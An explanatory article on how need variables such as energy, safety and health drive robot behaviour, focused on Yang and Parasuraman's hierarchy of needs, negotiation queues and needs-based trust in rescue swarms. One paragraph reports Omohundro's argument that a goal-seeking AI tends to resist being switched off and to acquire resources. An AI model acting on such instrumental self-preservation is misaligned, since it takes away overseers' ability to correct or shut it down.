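# Safety, energy and health needs as drivers of behaviour in multi-robot teams

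## What it means to give a robot needs

In robotics, a need is a condition that a robot must maintain to keep working, such as a charged battery, an undamaged body, or a safe distance from fire or falling rubble. Some designers represent these conditions as numbers in the robot's control program and use them to decide what the robot does first. In a simple case, a delivery robot interrupts its round at 20% battery and drives to a charger. More elaborate designs give each robot several needs and a rule for choosing among them, and put many such robots in one team. One robot's needs then affect the others. A robot that goes to recharge leaves its share of the work unfinished, and two robots with low batteries may head for the same charger.

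Here, a robot "needs" energy in the sense that its program tracks its charge as a number and applies a rule when that number falls. The word does not imply that the robot feels anything.

### Need variables, set points, deficits and drives

A search robot might have a battery, a body that collisions can damage, and a scanner that measures how near it is to hazards. Its designers could give it three need variables, energy, health and safety, each ranging from 0 to 1. A need variable is a number inside an agent that records how well the agent is meeting a condition for its own functioning. Energy is the fraction of charge left in the battery, so a quarter-full battery gives 0.25. Health starts at 1 and falls as self-tests find damaged parts, and safety falls as hazards come closer.

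The set point is the desired value of a need variable, which is 1 for all three needs here. The deficit is the distance between the variable and its set point, so the quarter-full battery has a deficit of 0.75. The program uses the deficits to compute a single number, the drive, which the agent acts to reduce.

A set point can lie below the top of the scale, because a robot can run too hot as well as too cold. In some simulations in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025), energy runs from −1 to 1 with a set point of 0, so overfeeding creates a deficit just as starving does. Agents of this type, which earn reward for moving their need variables towards their set points, are called homeostatic agents, after homeostasis, the regulation by which a living body keeps its temperature, blood sugar and so on within limits.

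Designers also make an important choice about what each variable covers. "Safety", for example, can include more than the robot's own safety. In *Needs-driven Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Cooperation in Rescue Missions*, Yang and Parasuraman (2020) rank the safety of people around the robot equally with collision avoidance, and give both priority over the battery.

### Where the idea comes from

The neurophysiologist William Grey Walter built two small wheeled robots, Elmer and Elsie, in Bristol in the late 1940s. *The first biologically inspired robots* (Holland, 2003) uses archive material to explain how these "tortoises" were meant to recharge themselves. Moderate light attracted a tortoise and very bright light repelled it. Walter put a charger and a 20-watt lamp inside a hutch. When the battery was full, the tortoise's amplifier was sensitive enough for the lamp to register as very bright,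 so the tortoise stayed out. As the battery ran down, the amplifier weakened, the same lamp registered as moderate, and the tortoise drove in. The charger held it there until the battery was full and the lamp repelled it again. The battery's charge thus changed the robot's behaviour directly, without the circuit storing a value for hunger.

Holland found no record of a tortoise completing the whole planned cycle, and Walter conceded that most of them, left to themselves, would run out of power somewhere on the floor. After the lamp set the hutch on fire, the replacement hutch had a lamp but no charger. According to *Grey Walter's Tortoises* (2015), a circuit-by-circuit account, neither a restored original nor the modern replicas have shown the low-battery effect.

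The tortoises put avoiding obstacles before feeding. When the shell touched an obstacle, the amplifier turned into an oscillator that made the robot butt and turn, and no lamp could attract it until it was clear. An archive note describes two tortoises, Elmer and Elsie, circling each other, each attracted by the other's headlamp, until the light came on in the hutch, their one source of food, and both jostled to get in. Holland suspects that this description is misleading. Both robots carried lit candles so that a long photographic exposure would trace their paths, and the candles were bright enough to attract a tortoise, so they probably produced part of the supposed social behaviour.

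In 1961 the Japanese psychologist Masanao Toda proposed a thought experiment called the Solitary Fungus Eater. *Embodied Cognitive Science*, a chapter of the textbook *Understanding Intelligence*, retells it. A robot alone on a distant planet collects uranium ore and earns more reward the more it collects. It runs on a local fungus. Every activity, including thinking, uses up fungus, and the robot dies when its store is empty. Toda wanted psychologists to study whole creatures like this, which must see, move, choose and feed themselves, instead of testing memory or perception in isolation. According to *Robotics and Emotion* (2012), by Pfeifer, Ishiguro and colleagues, he also regarded emotions as survival mechanisms. Fear, for example, would have made a person in the wilderness stop exploring and look for an escape.

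The chapter draws on the story to define a self-sufficient agent as one that can avoid deficits from which it cannot recover, including deficits in its work. If a can-collecting robot spends too long at the charger, more cans may build up on the floor than it can ever clear, even though its battery is fine.

David McFarland, who studied animal behaviour, worked on the same problem with real machines. He and the AI researcher Luc Steels devised a small robot world that was later housed in a Brussels laboratory. Constructor University's *Robot Ecosystem* describes a charging station under a bright white light, simple robots that use the light to find it, and "competitors", which are boxes of lamps that draw on the same energy supply. McFarland and Emmet Spier studied cycles of working and refuelling, and showed that a robot can manage two resources with a rule based only on its deficit in each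 resource and on cues that the resource is near. Wawerla and Vaughan (2008), in *Optimal Robot Recharging Strategies For Time Discounted Labour*, object that this rule only reacts and does not plan ahead, so it copes badly when switching between activities carries a penalty.

The psychologist Abraham Maslow proposed in 1943 that human needs form a hierarchy, with physiological needs such as food at the bottom, followed by safety, belonging, esteem and self-actualisation (the full use of one's abilities). *Hierarchical Needs Based Self-Adaptive Framework For Cooperative Multi-Robot System* (Yang, 2020) adapts this hierarchy to robot teams. It has its own five levels and swaps the bottom two, so that safety comes before energy. This order seems reasonable for robots, because a robot usually has some minutes to respond to a low battery but may have no time to respond to an imminent collision.

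### Four ways to turn needs into priorities

Suppose the search robot is down to 25% battery, slightly damaged and near a hazard when a team-mate calls for help. The designers have given each need a weight and valued answering the call at 3.5 on the same scale.

| Need | Need variable | Set point | Deficit | Weight | Weighted deficit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.90 | 1 | 0.10 | 6 | 0.6 |
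| Energy | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 | 4 | 3.0 |
| Health | 0.90 | 1 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.2 |

Strict ordering does not use the weights. A robot considers a higher need only once every lower one has passed a threshold. If the safety value must be above 0.80 and the battery must hold at least 30%, the robot passes the safety test, fails the energy test and drives to the charger. It does not consider the value of the call for help, so it would respond the same way to a call worth 3,500 as to one worth 3.5. At 31% battery it would have passed both tests and could have gone to help.

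Yang's robots behave roughly this way, in that one that runs low on energy recharges before it finishes its task. Yang's later survey, *Utility Theory based Cognitive Modeling in the Application of Robotics* (2023), describes fixed priorities as the usual choice in behaviour-based robots, which run many simple behaviours side by side instead of planning from a model of the world. Fixed priorities are simple, and a designer can check in advance which need comes first, but someone has to choose the threshold at which a need takes over. Wawerla and Vaughan call a fixed battery threshold the standard approach in both research and commercial robots, but they had earlier found that a robot with an adjustable threshold got more done in a surveying task.

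A fixed weighted sum multiplies each need by its weight and adds the results, so the robot can trade one need against another. The three weighted deficits add up to 3.8, more than the 3.5 that the call for help is worth, but recharging would remove only the energy part, 3.0, so the robot goes to help. It would return to the charger only if 4 times the energy deficit exceeded 3.5, which happens below 12.5% battery. A careful designer would also subtract the energy that helping uses and check that the robot can still reach the charger afterwards. Trading needs in this way is worrying when safety is one of them, because even a total loss of safety counts for no more than 6 in this robot, so a call worth 7 would send it into any hazard.

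Training can set the weights without changing the arithmetic. In the example, the robot recharges only if the energy weight is above 3.5 / 0.75, or about 4.67. If a few episodes of stranded robots raise the weight from 4 to 5, the weighted deficit rises to 3.75 and the robot recharges. The argument for learning the weights is that designers seldom know the right ones. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues, 2024) criticises an earlier model in which George Konidaris and Andrew Barto supplied the priorities from outside, because animals work out their priorities by an internal mechanism. However, learned weights reflect whatever the training rewarded, and perhaps nobody has examined those rewards closely.

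Drive reduction goes back to the psychologist Clark Hull, who held in 1943 that organisms act so as to reduce their drives. The modern version belongs to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin defined the reward as the fall in drive from one step to the next:

r = β(D_t − D_{t+1})

Here D_t is the drive now, D_{t+1} is the drive one step later, and β is a positive constant that sets the scale. The reward is positive when the drive falls and negative when it rises.

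How the deficits enter the drive affects what the agent then learns. If the drive is the plain weighted sum, half a battery's charge always reduces it by 4 × 0.5 = 2.0, whether the battery was nearly flat or half full. Many designers square the deficits instead. For the search robot, the drive becomes 6 × (safety deficit)² + 4 × (energy deficit)² + 2 × (health deficit)². Half a battery's charge then reduces the drive by 4 × (0.5625 − 0.0625) = 2.0 if the energy deficit starts at 0.75, but by only 4 × 0.25 = 1.0 if it starts at 0.5. Urgency therefore grows smoothly with the deficit, without a threshold.

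The constant β in effect sets how much the robot's own condition counts relative to everything else it earns reward for. If the agent has no other source of reward, β only rescales the reward. But the search robot can also earn 3.5 for helping its team-mate. A full recharge reduces its squared drive by 2.25, so it earns 2.25 for recharging with β = 1 and 4.5 with β = 2. The robot therefore helps when β = 1, but recharges and leaves its team-mate waiting when β = 2.

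Reinforcement learning also gives the drive a forward look that Hull's theory lacked. As Laurencon and colleagues point out, simple drive reduction cannot explain why an animal eats before it is hungry. A learning agent counts future rewards too, multiplying each by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, for every step of delay. Adding up all the rewards from now on gives

β[D_0 − (1 − γ)(D_1 + γD_2 + γ²D_3 + …)]

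Because the present drive D_0 is fixed, the agent can raise its total reward only by lowering the discounted sum of its future drives, and charging before a long trip does that. An agent rewarded for the act of charging could gain reward by repeatedly draining its battery on purpose and refilling it. Under drive reduction, draining loses as much reward as refilling gains, and the loss comes first, so discounting makes the cycle a net loss.

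It is less clear whether all the needs should be combined into one drive. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, compared two designs in a simulated grid with four resources, one for each need variable. One agent learned from a single drive over all the deficits. The other had a separate learner for each need, which scored the possible moves for that need, and the agent made the move with the highest total score. The agent with separate learners reached stable levels sooner and needed almost no random exploration. Halfway through, the researchers froze one need variable at 20, far outside the range the agents had encountered. The single-drive agent then regulated the other three needs badly and did not clearly recover, while the agent with separate learners kept them steady. A faulty battery gauge could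 cause a similar problem in a real robot, though a simple simulated grid is weak evidence for that.

### Built-in needs and self-preservation as a means

A machine can protect itself without having any need variable. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a system capable of planning ahead will tend to protect itself almost whatever its goal is. A system whose only goal is to play good chess, for example, ranks plans by how much good chess they lead to. Plans that end with somebody switching it off lead to very little, so it acts to avoid them unless its designers have built in something that weighs against doing so. Omohundro also argued that such a system will try to acquire resources, since most goals are easier to reach with more of them. His "drives" are tendencies that follow from having a goal, not numbers computed from deficits. Protecting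 oneself because survival serves some other goal is called instrumental self-preservation. Toda's Fungus Eater fits this description because its reward comes from ore, and fungus matters only as fuel for finding more ore.

A robot with a built-in energy need and a robot that recharges only so that it can keep working can look the same from outside, since both go to the charger. They behave differently when survival stops being useful. Wawerla and Vaughan worked out such a case, in which a robot earns reward only for work, and work loses value the later the robot does it. If the first shift earns R and each further cycle of recharging and working earns a fraction q of the one before, returning to the charger forever earns R + qR + q²R + …, or R/(1 − q). The robot could instead spend the energy for the return trip on work, which earns a small bonus on top of R but strands it for good. If q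 is one half, the later shifts together are worth as much as the first, and the robot should go back unless the bonus exceeds R. If q is one hundredth, they add only about 1% of R, and the robot should probably work until it stops. Wawerla and Vaughan suggest rescue missions as an example of such urgent work. A robot with a built-in energy need would still earn reward for recharging, since an empty battery keeps its drive high even after the work has lost its value.

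How a lone robot handles its needs matters only for engineering and for whether the work gets done, but in a team it also affects others. With the same battery, damage and call for help, the search robot abandoned its team-mate under strict ordering and went to help it under the weighted sum. Other designs lead robots to give away some of their charge, take food that another robot needs, or trust a partner less because its needs differ from theirs. The question for any team of agents with needs, whether rescue robots or language models with limited energy, is therefore how those needs lead the agents to treat one another.

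## A five-level order of needs for rescue robots

A team of robots has to decide which robot does each job and which goes first. *When Multi-Robot Systems Meet Agentic AI* (2026), a review, says teams are used because a single robot is limited, for example in battery life and sensor range. It describes much of what structured teams share as a ledger of commitments about who will do what. In 2020 Qin Yang and Ramviyas Parasuraman, roboticists at the University of Georgia, proposed that robots could reach these commitments by comparing their needs. Their Self-Adaptive Swarm System gives every robot the same ordered list of needs, which the robots use to settle conflicts without a leader.

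### The five levels

| Level | Need | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety | Avoiding collisions and attacks, working safely around people |
| 2 | Basic needs | Energy and available time |
| 3 | Capability | Whether the robot's hardware suits the task |
| 4 | Teaming | Gains and costs for the group, such as distance travelled |
| 5 | Learning | Improving its own abilities through experience |

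The system applies these levels in strict order and reverses Maslow's two lowest levels. The doctoral thesis *Self-Adaptive Swarm System* (Yang, 2022) explains that safety comes first to protect the people and machines the robot works with.

The thesis also writes the order as a set of formulas, one for each level. The formula for basic needs is

E[N_b] = Σ B_i · P(B_i | X, T, N_s)

Here B_i is the value of one feature, such as the battery level or the quality of the data link. X is what the robot perceives and what other robots have told it, T is its task, and N_s is its safety need. The formula weights each feature's value by its probability, which depends on the safety need one level down. The formula for capability depends on basic needs in the same way, and each higher level depends on the one below it. In the swarm simulations, the robots compare battery levels and the urgency of their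 tasks instead of estimating these probabilities.

By 2022, Yang had loosened the ordering somewhat. The thesis allows several needs to act on a robot at once, with one dominating the decision. Lower needs are the most likely to dominate.

Each robot runs its list of needs as a behaviour tree, a branching plan that the program works through repeatedly from left to right. At some branching points the program runs the branches in order until one fails, and at others until one succeeds. Yang and Parasuraman's tree for rescue work contains conditions for safety, basic needs, capability and usefulness to the group, along with steps for planning, negotiating and acting. A robot with a flat battery fails the test for basic needs, so it never checks whether it could carry an injured person.

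### Choosing a task, a place and a path

The robots plan in three stages: selection, formation and routing. In selection, they divide themselves among the tasks. Each task has an urgency value, a minimum number of robots and a time limit. Each robot looks for the division of the team that uses the least total energy. Yang treats this as a linear partition problem, in which an ordered list is cut into consecutive groups.

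In formation, the robots in a group stand at the corners of a regular polygon around their task, so four robots form a square. The first corner is due north of the task, and the rest follow clockwise. Each robot calculates its distance to every corner and sends these distances to the rest of its group. Once all the robots have the same table of distances, they choose corners in turn.

In routing, each robot finds the shortest path to its corner. It can only move at a constant speed or stop, so when two paths clash, one robot has to wait.

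Every robot makes these plans for itself, and the plans can disagree. One robot may have placed itself in the first group while another has counted on it for the second. The robots therefore negotiate over a shared priority queue, which is a list of robots in order of who chooses or moves first:

1. Each robot sorts the list by the first need in the rule, for example by the urgency of each robot's task, and broadcasts the result.
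2. Each robot compares the lists it receives with its own.
3. If all the lists match, the robots announce that the negotiation is over and carry out the plan.
4. If some entries conflict, the robots sort those entries by the next need in the rule and broadcast again.

A school register works in a similar way, with pupils in order of surname and, where surnames match, of first name.

Before negotiating over paths, the robots exchange lists of possible collisions and merge any lists that have a robot in common. If robot 1 may hit robot 2, and robot 2 may hit robot 3, all three join one queue. A separate pair on the other side of the site negotiates on its own. The robot at the front of the queue moves, and the others stop until it is clear.

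The robot at the front may still be unable to move because the others are in its way. A later paper, *How Can Robots Trust Each Other For Better Cooperation?* (Yang and Parasuraman, 2021), adds a rule for such deadlocks. When no robot in the queue can move, the system swaps the order so each robot gets a chance to go first.

### Two robots on one path

Suppose robot A has 35% of its charge and robot B has 80%. They are working on the same task, and both need to drive through the same narrow, ten-step passage. In Yang's simulations, moving one step uses 0.1% of the battery, standing still for one step uses 0.04%, and a round of messages uses 0.01%.

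The robots sort first by task, where they tie, and then by energy. If the robot with less energy goes first, A crosses while B waits for ten steps. Giving priority to the robot with more energy reverses the order.

| Rule | A's charge afterwards | B's charge afterwards | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low energy first | 33.98% | 78.58% | 2.44 |
| High energy first | 33.58% | 78.98% | 2.44 |

The total is the same either way, and the rule only determines which robot loses 0.4% by waiting. Under low-energy-first, the robot with more charge waits, so the weaker one stays in the field for longer.

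The order has a larger effect when the robots choose places. Suppose A is 10 steps from the north corner and 14 from the south corner, while B is 12 steps from the north corner and 20 from the south. If A chooses first, it takes the north corner and B goes south, for a total of 30 steps. If B chooses first, it takes the north corner and A goes south, for a total of 26. Low-energy-first lets A choose first, which saves A four steps but adds four to the team's total. With the robots in other positions, the same rule could save steps for both A and the team.

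The result also changes if B's task is more urgent than A's. Under a rule that sorts by task first and by low energy second, B goes ahead, although A has less than half its charge. This is compatible with the hierarchy, which places energy below capability and therefore considers it earlier. (Yang's paper places the urgency of a task at the third level in one passage and at the fourth in another, but both are above energy.) The hierarchy determines whether a robot has enough charge to work at all, and the queue then orders the robots that do. A robot that barely passes the energy test therefore gets priority for its low battery only when tasks are equally urgent.

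### What the simulations measured

Yang tested the system with 20 simulated robots and three tasks, and ran ten trials for each of four rules. One rule put high energy first. Another put low energy first and also used the order of the tasks. The other two sorted by task and then by high or low energy. All four rules used the same ten sets of starting charges, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 10%.

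Sorting by task and then by low energy gave the best results. Under every rule, the robots spent almost a third of their energy on negotiating and agreeing. A round of messages uses only a tenth as much energy as a step of movement, so if messages accounted for that whole third and movement for the rest, the robots exchanged about five rounds of messages for every step they took.

In a second test, with starting charges that varied more widely, both low-energy rules again did better than both high-energy rules. Yang attributes this to fewer conflicts but does not explain why the low-energy rules should lead to fewer. If a robot's starting charge is unrelated to its position, sorting by charge in either direction amounts to calling the robots in a random order, so neither direction should have an advantage.

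A difference could develop once the robots start to move. Suppose robot A has 50.0% charge and robot B has 49.9%. Under high-energy-first, A moves and B waits. After two steps A has 49.80% and B has 49.82%, so if the robots sort again, B gets priority and A has to stop. Under low-energy-first, B moves, its charge falls further below A's, and it keeps priority. A more stable order might well produce fewer conflicts. Chance may also have contributed, since each rule had only ten trials.

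Yang also compared the Self-Adaptive Swarm System with collision-aware task allocation, a method by Wu, Varadharajan and Beltrame in which robots bid for tasks in an auction and allow for possible collisions. Because the swarm system has no auctioneer, Yang put the auction method's way of valuing tasks into the swarm system's own negotiation. The swarm system's usual method had fewer conflicts than this hybrid when both used the low-energy-first rule. Yang suggests that the usual method removes many conflicts early, when the robots choose their corners, while the hybrid deals with them only when paths clash. This is a plausible advantage for the formation stage, but the comparison did not include the original auction method.

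Negotiating takes more energy as the team grows. Yang tested 5 robots with one task, 10 with two, 15 with three and 20 with four. Conflicts increased rapidly, and messages took a growing share of the energy. Every robot was in contact with every other, so a team of 5 had 10 pairs and a team of 20 had 190. Yang acknowledges that this arrangement is inefficient for large groups, although the paper's comparison of robot systems lists this system's scale as infinite. The simulator could not handle more than 20 robots.

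A final set of trials added tasks while the robots were working. The table gives the results for three tasks that arrived one after another.

| Rule | Lowest | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| High energy first | 55.52 | 69.42 | 64.18 |
| Low energy first | 45.70 | 63.09 | 56.00 |
| Task, then high energy | 56.75 | 70.04 | 63.24 |
| Task, then low energy | 49.18 | 63.25 | 56.62 |

The figures that the paper labels "energy level" must be energy used, not the charge left at the end. Yang names the two low-energy rules as the best, although the high-energy rules have higher figures. Yang also writes that robots use more of their batteries when they have to deal with conflicts, and the mean for the task-then-low-energy rule falls from 56.62 to 41.20 in trials without conflicts. Low-energy-first therefore used about 8 points less energy than high-energy-first. Sorting by task made little difference,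 as expected when only one task was waiting at a time.

The same comparison gives a second estimate of how much energy negotiation uses. Dealing with conflicts accounted for 27% of the energy when the tasks arrived singly, 28% when one task came first and two followed, and 22% when two came first and one followed. These shares are a little below the one-third that Yang reported for tasks known from the start.

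All the robots were simulated, and the site had no obstacles, so the only dangers were other robots. Because the robots were identical, the capability level had little effect beyond ranking the tasks. Yang put off testing the two highest levels. The reported results also do not show a robot stopping work to recharge, the behaviour that a strict ordering of needs most obviously requires.

### Carriers, suppliers and observers

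Robots in a real rescue team would differ in what they can do, so Yang and Parasuraman divided them into three roles. Carriers move injured people and valuables to shelter. Suppliers bring medicine, food, tools and spare parts. Observers, such as drones, survey the site. They are fast and see far but have small batteries.

The paper offers a mathematical argument that mixed teams rescue more people than uniform ones. The expected time for a trip to the rescue site and back is

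E(T) = 2l/v + 2t_c·cn/s

where l is the distance, v is the speed, t_c is the time each obstacle takes, n is the number of obstacles, s is the sensing range and c is a constant. A longer sensing range means fewer encounters with obstacles and so a quicker trip. Each rescued person also takes up one unit of carrying space and one unit of supplies, so the number of people that a team can rescue on one trip is whichever is smaller, its total space or its total supplies.

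Suppose a carrier has 8 units of space and 1 of supplies, a supplier has 1 unit of space and 8 of supplies, and each person rescued needs one unit of both. Six carriers have 48 units of space but only 6 of supplies, so they rescue 6 people. Six suppliers also rescue 6, because they have only 6 units of space. A team of three carriers and three suppliers has 27 units of each and rescues 27 people.

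The conclusion follows easily because Yang and Parasuraman assume that each type of robot is short of something another type has. They also assume that observers can see without limit and that all uniform teams do about equally well. But if one ignores charging time, as they do for simplicity, their own formulas make a team of observers the best uniform team. They also treat trip length as Poisson-distributed, though they had assumed this only for the number of obstacles. This error does not affect the comparison between carriers alone and carriers with suppliers, because both teams take equally long and the time cancels out.

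The argument about energy has a more serious problem. Yang and Parasuraman conclude that the mixed team uses less energy in total, but their inequality has the wrong sign, because each rescue uses one unit of energy in their model and they have just shown that the mixed team rescues more people. In the example above, if each team uses 12 units on travel, the carriers use 18 in total and the mixed team uses 39. The energy per person rescued does fall, from 3 units to about 1.4.

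They also ran simulations with carriers and observers but no suppliers, obstacles or limit on supplies. A carrier could rescue eight people per trip and an observer one. Carriers working alone moved at a tenth of an observer's speed because they could not see far enough to go faster safely. When the two types cooperated, carriers doubled their speed and observers halved theirs. A robot whose charge fell below 30% left to recharge for ten seconds. Each of the four teams had ten five-minute trials.

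Multiplying the number of robots by speed and load gives a rough prediction, if one leaves out the charging stops.

| Team | Calculation | Relative rescue rate |
|---|---|---|
| Six carriers | 6 × 1 × 8 | 48 |
| Six observers | 6 × 10 × 1 | 60 |
| Three of each, working separately | 3 × 1 × 8 + 3 × 10 × 1 | 54 |
| Three of each, cooperating | 3 × 2 × 8 + 3 × 5 × 1 | 63 |

In the simulations, the cooperating team rescued the most people, used the least energy per person rescued and varied least from trial to trial. The team whose members worked separately ranked in the middle. The speeds and loads that the researchers chose largely determined the ranking by number of people rescued. The simulations illustrate how robots with different strengths can help one another, but they provide little evidence about the hierarchy of needs because no team worked without it for comparison.

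### Whose safety comes first

All these papers put safety at the bottom of the hierarchy, where it overrides everything else, but they define it differently. The swarm paper includes working safely around people. Yang and Parasuraman go further in the rescue paper, where a robot must first guarantee people's security and health, for example by protecting them from radiation. In *Self-Adaptive Swarm System (SASS)*, a short summary of the doctoral project, Yang lists collision avoidance and "human-safety control". In the 2021 trust paper, which groups robots by how alike their needs are, the simulated robots' safety needs consist of their own health points (a score that falls when a robot passes through radiation), speed and sensing range.

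Health also moves between levels.

| Work | What "safety" covers | Where health belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Rescue paper, 2020, by Yang and Parasuraman | People's safety, avoiding collisions | People's health, under safety |
| Trust paper, 2021, by Yang and Parasuraman, worked example | A single safety value | A separate need with the lowest weight |
| Trust paper, 2021, by Yang and Parasuraman, simulation | The robot's own health points, speed and sensing range | The robot's health, under safety |
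| Thesis, 2022, by Yang | Detecting collisions and faults, to protect the robot, people and friendly agents | The robot's health, under capability |

These differences would matter in a real emergency. Suppose a robot with 25% of its health points is at the edge of a radioactive area, and an injured person is lying inside. If safety means not harming people, the robot meets its lowest need as long as it does not run into anyone, even if it just stands still. It can then turn to its next need, its battery.

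If safety means protecting people, the need is unmet as long as someone is in danger. A robot that follows the order strictly will then attempt a rescue whatever its battery level, because energy ranks below safety. It may run out of charge halfway and help nobody. To prevent this, a designer would have to add a check that the rescue can succeed, which the order of needs alone does not include.

If safety means the robot's own health points, the robot leaves. In the 2021 simulations, a robot below 30% health or charge goes to a resting place for 30 seconds and then returns to the starting position for the next round. This is arguably reasonable, because damaged robots move more slowly and see less far. A robot that recovers first may rescue more people later, but the person in the radioactive area has to wait.

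Under the thesis's arrangement, damage to the robot would count at the third level. The robot would address safety and energy first, then determine that it was unfit for this task. It might leave the rescue to a healthier team-mate and take on lighter work instead of withdrawing altogether, as the 2021 robot would.

A team-mate in danger raises the same problem. The thesis counts friendly agents under safety, so a robot should treat rubble falling towards a team-mate as a lowest-level need, but it gives no rule for when the robot can save only itself or the team-mate. When safety means a robot's own health points, damage to a team-mate does not affect the robot's safety need. The damage could still matter at the teaming level, because losing a member makes the group less effective, but the robot reaches that level only after meeting its own health, battery and capability needs.

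Yang and Parasuraman suggest an interruption mechanism that would let people stop and redirect the robots in an emergency, but they did not build one. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026) divides safety into narrower parts, listing 61 requirements under safety and risk mitigation. It assigns the robot's "safe mode" to the robot alone, while preserving a safe state is partly the human's job, partly the robot's and partly shared. A hierarchy that separated "do not harm people", "protect people" and "stay undamaged" could at least rank them.

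### Robots that change their needs

Yang warns that robots may change their needs as the situation changes, especially in hostile or unpredictable places, and that this may lead to "chaos in the system", with robots using more energy and doing less useful work. This could happen in the negotiation if A, with 35% charge, still follows low-energy-first but B, with 80%, has switched to high-energy-first. Each robot then puts itself first in its list, so the lists do not match, and they never will if the rule contains no further need to sort by. In each round of waiting and exchanging messages, the two robots together lose 0.1% of charge, as much as a step of movement uses. If A had switched instead of B, each robot would put the other first and neither would move.

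The swarm system cannot forbid such changes, because they are part of its purpose. A robot normally tries to meet the requirements of its task with little energy, but it is supposed to put safety first when a collision threatens. It is difficult to let robots respond to their own circumstances while keeping them to a common rule for the queue, and Yang leaves this problem to future work. In the simulations, all the robots in a trial followed the same rule throughout, so the trials did not measure how much disorder a mixture of rules would cause.

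The closest test on physical robots concerns a different part of Yang's work. *Game-theoretic Utility Tree for Multi-Robot Cooperative Pursuit Strategy* (Yang, 2022) used the Robotarium, a Georgia Tech facility where researchers can remotely run up to 20 small robots on a 3.2 by 2 metre surface. One or more pursuers tried to catch an evader. The pursuers first chose whether to surround it in a circle or a semicircle, and then whether to head straight for it or keep it at a constant bearing. They made each choice by calculating the expected energy use and distance against the evader's possible moves.

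A single pursuer using the method always headed straight for the evader and did no better than a robot with that fixed tactic. Three pursuers using it did better than those using either fixed tactic, and the difference was clearer when the pursuers were only slightly faster than the evader than when they were much faster. Yang ran the methods in simulation and on the robots, but describes the ten trials in each setting as simulation trials, so it is unclear how much the physical robots contributed to the averages. The pursuers' calculations covered only energy and distance, and the experiment did not test the safety level or the negotiation over a shared queue.

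## Trust measured by how alike two robots' needs are

Robots can compare their needs to decide whom to work with, as well as who moves first. *How Can Robots Trust Each Other?* (Yang and Parasuraman, 2021) proposes that a robot should trust another robot more the more alike their needs are. One robot calculates a number about another, called relative needs entropy. A low number means that the two robots' needs have similar proportions, and is treated as high trust.

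Yang and Parasuraman argue that earlier trust models for software agents judge the other agent by its past behaviour and ignore the characteristics of the trusting agent. They also mention Tucker Balch's 1997 measure, social entropy, which measures how varied a group of robots' behaviour is but does not clearly connect that behaviour with the robots' motives. The new measure treats robots' needs as their motives and compares them directly. In a summary of the doctoral project, Yang says it describes how reliable and stable the relationships in a team are.

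### From needs to shares to trust

To rate another robot, a robot needs both robots' need variables and the weight of each need. It then takes three steps:

1. It multiplies every need variable by the weight of that need.
2. It divides each result by the total, which turns the needs into shares that add up to 1.
3. It compares its own shares with the other robot's by calculating their relative entropy.

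Relative entropy, also known as the Kullback–Leibler distance, comes from information theory. It measures the cost of assuming one distribution when a different one is true. Suppose a telegraph company gives its shortest codes to the letters it expects most often. If the real messages use letters in other proportions, they come out longer than necessary, and the relative entropy is the average waste per letter. For two robots the formula is

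T(R₁‖R₂) = Σ d₁ₖ · log(d₁ₖ / d₂ₖ)

Here d₁ₖ is need k's share of the first robot's total, and d₂ₖ is its share of the second robot's total. The result is 0 if all the shares match and grows as the shares differ more.

The paper's first example has three robots with needs for safety, energy and health.

| Robot | Safety, energy, health | Multiplied by 6, 4 and 2 | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86, 120, 30 | 516, 480, 60 | 0.489, 0.455, 0.057 |
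| 2 | 20, 30, 10 | 120, 120, 20 | 0.462, 0.462, 0.077 |
| 3 | 80, 115, 25 | 480, 460, 50 | 0.485, 0.465, 0.051 |

When robot 1 rates robot 2, safety contributes 0.02788, energy −0.00694 and health −0.01721, which add up to 0.00373. When it rates robot 3, the contributions are 0.00380, −0.00999 and 0.00669, or about 0.0005 in total. The smaller total means that robot 3's needs are more like robot 1's, so robot 1 trusts robot 3 more.

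In this example, the formula compares the robots' current levels rather than their deficits, so an energy value of 120 means that a robot has plenty of charge. The weights follow the order of needs, with safety given the largest and health the smallest. Yang and Parasuraman note that the weights might differ from robot to robot, but they use the same ones for all three robots.

A robot can also rate a whole group by adding up the members' needs before calculating the shares. In the second example, robot 1 rates one pair of robots with needs [82, 114, 24] and [79, 117, 23], and another with needs [40, 56, 12] and [56, 48, 15]. The results are 0.000915 and 0.007674, so robot 1 trusts the better-supplied pair more. Groups can rate each other in the same way. Yang and Parasuraman add that a robot's information about the others doesn't have to be accurate, because robots in the field must rely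 on what they perceive and what others send them.

### Choosing a team for the dangerous task

Yang and Parasuraman tried the measure in a rescue after a nuclear leak, simulated in the Unity game engine. Six carriers, four suppliers and two observers had to split into two teams of six. One team took an easy task, and the other took a hard one that was farther away and had more debris and radiation sources. As in the 2020 rescue model, each team's members pooled their carrying space and supplies. A team without an observer would have moved 30% more slowly, so each team got one.

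The program compared seven need variables: health points, speed, sensing range, battery charge, carrying capacity, supplies and observing range. It built the teams from the bottom up:

1. It went through every way of dividing the six carriers into two groups of three and kept the division with the highest relative needs entropy between the two halves.
2. It divided the suppliers into two pairs in the same way, and the observers into one and one.
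3. It joined the carriers to the suppliers, and then added the observers, again looking for the largest difference.

The carriers can be divided in only ten ways, the suppliers in three and the observers in one. Checking every possible pair of complete teams would take 120 comparisons. That would still be easy for twelve robots, but the number of comparisons avoided grows with the size of the team.

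The team with more trust among its own members then got the hard task. Yang and Parasuraman reason that people usually give difficult work to groups with reliable abilities and stable performance, and that trust within a group matters less for simple work. After each round, the robots returned to the start and the program formed new teams based on their current needs.

Three other methods competed with this one.

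| Method | How it forms teams |
|---|---|
| Distance | Each robot joins the nearer task until that team is full |
| Energy | The program ranks each type of robot by charge and sends the fuller half to the hard task |
| Health and distance | The program ranks each type by health and uses distance to break ties |

Each method had ten trials of ten minutes, and all methods used the same ten sets of starting conditions. At the start, charge averaged 80% (standard deviation 20%) and health averaged 90% (standard deviation 10%). Each step used 0.0045% of the battery, and a step through radiation also reduced health by 0.0003%. Robots below 30% charge or health had to rest before the next round.

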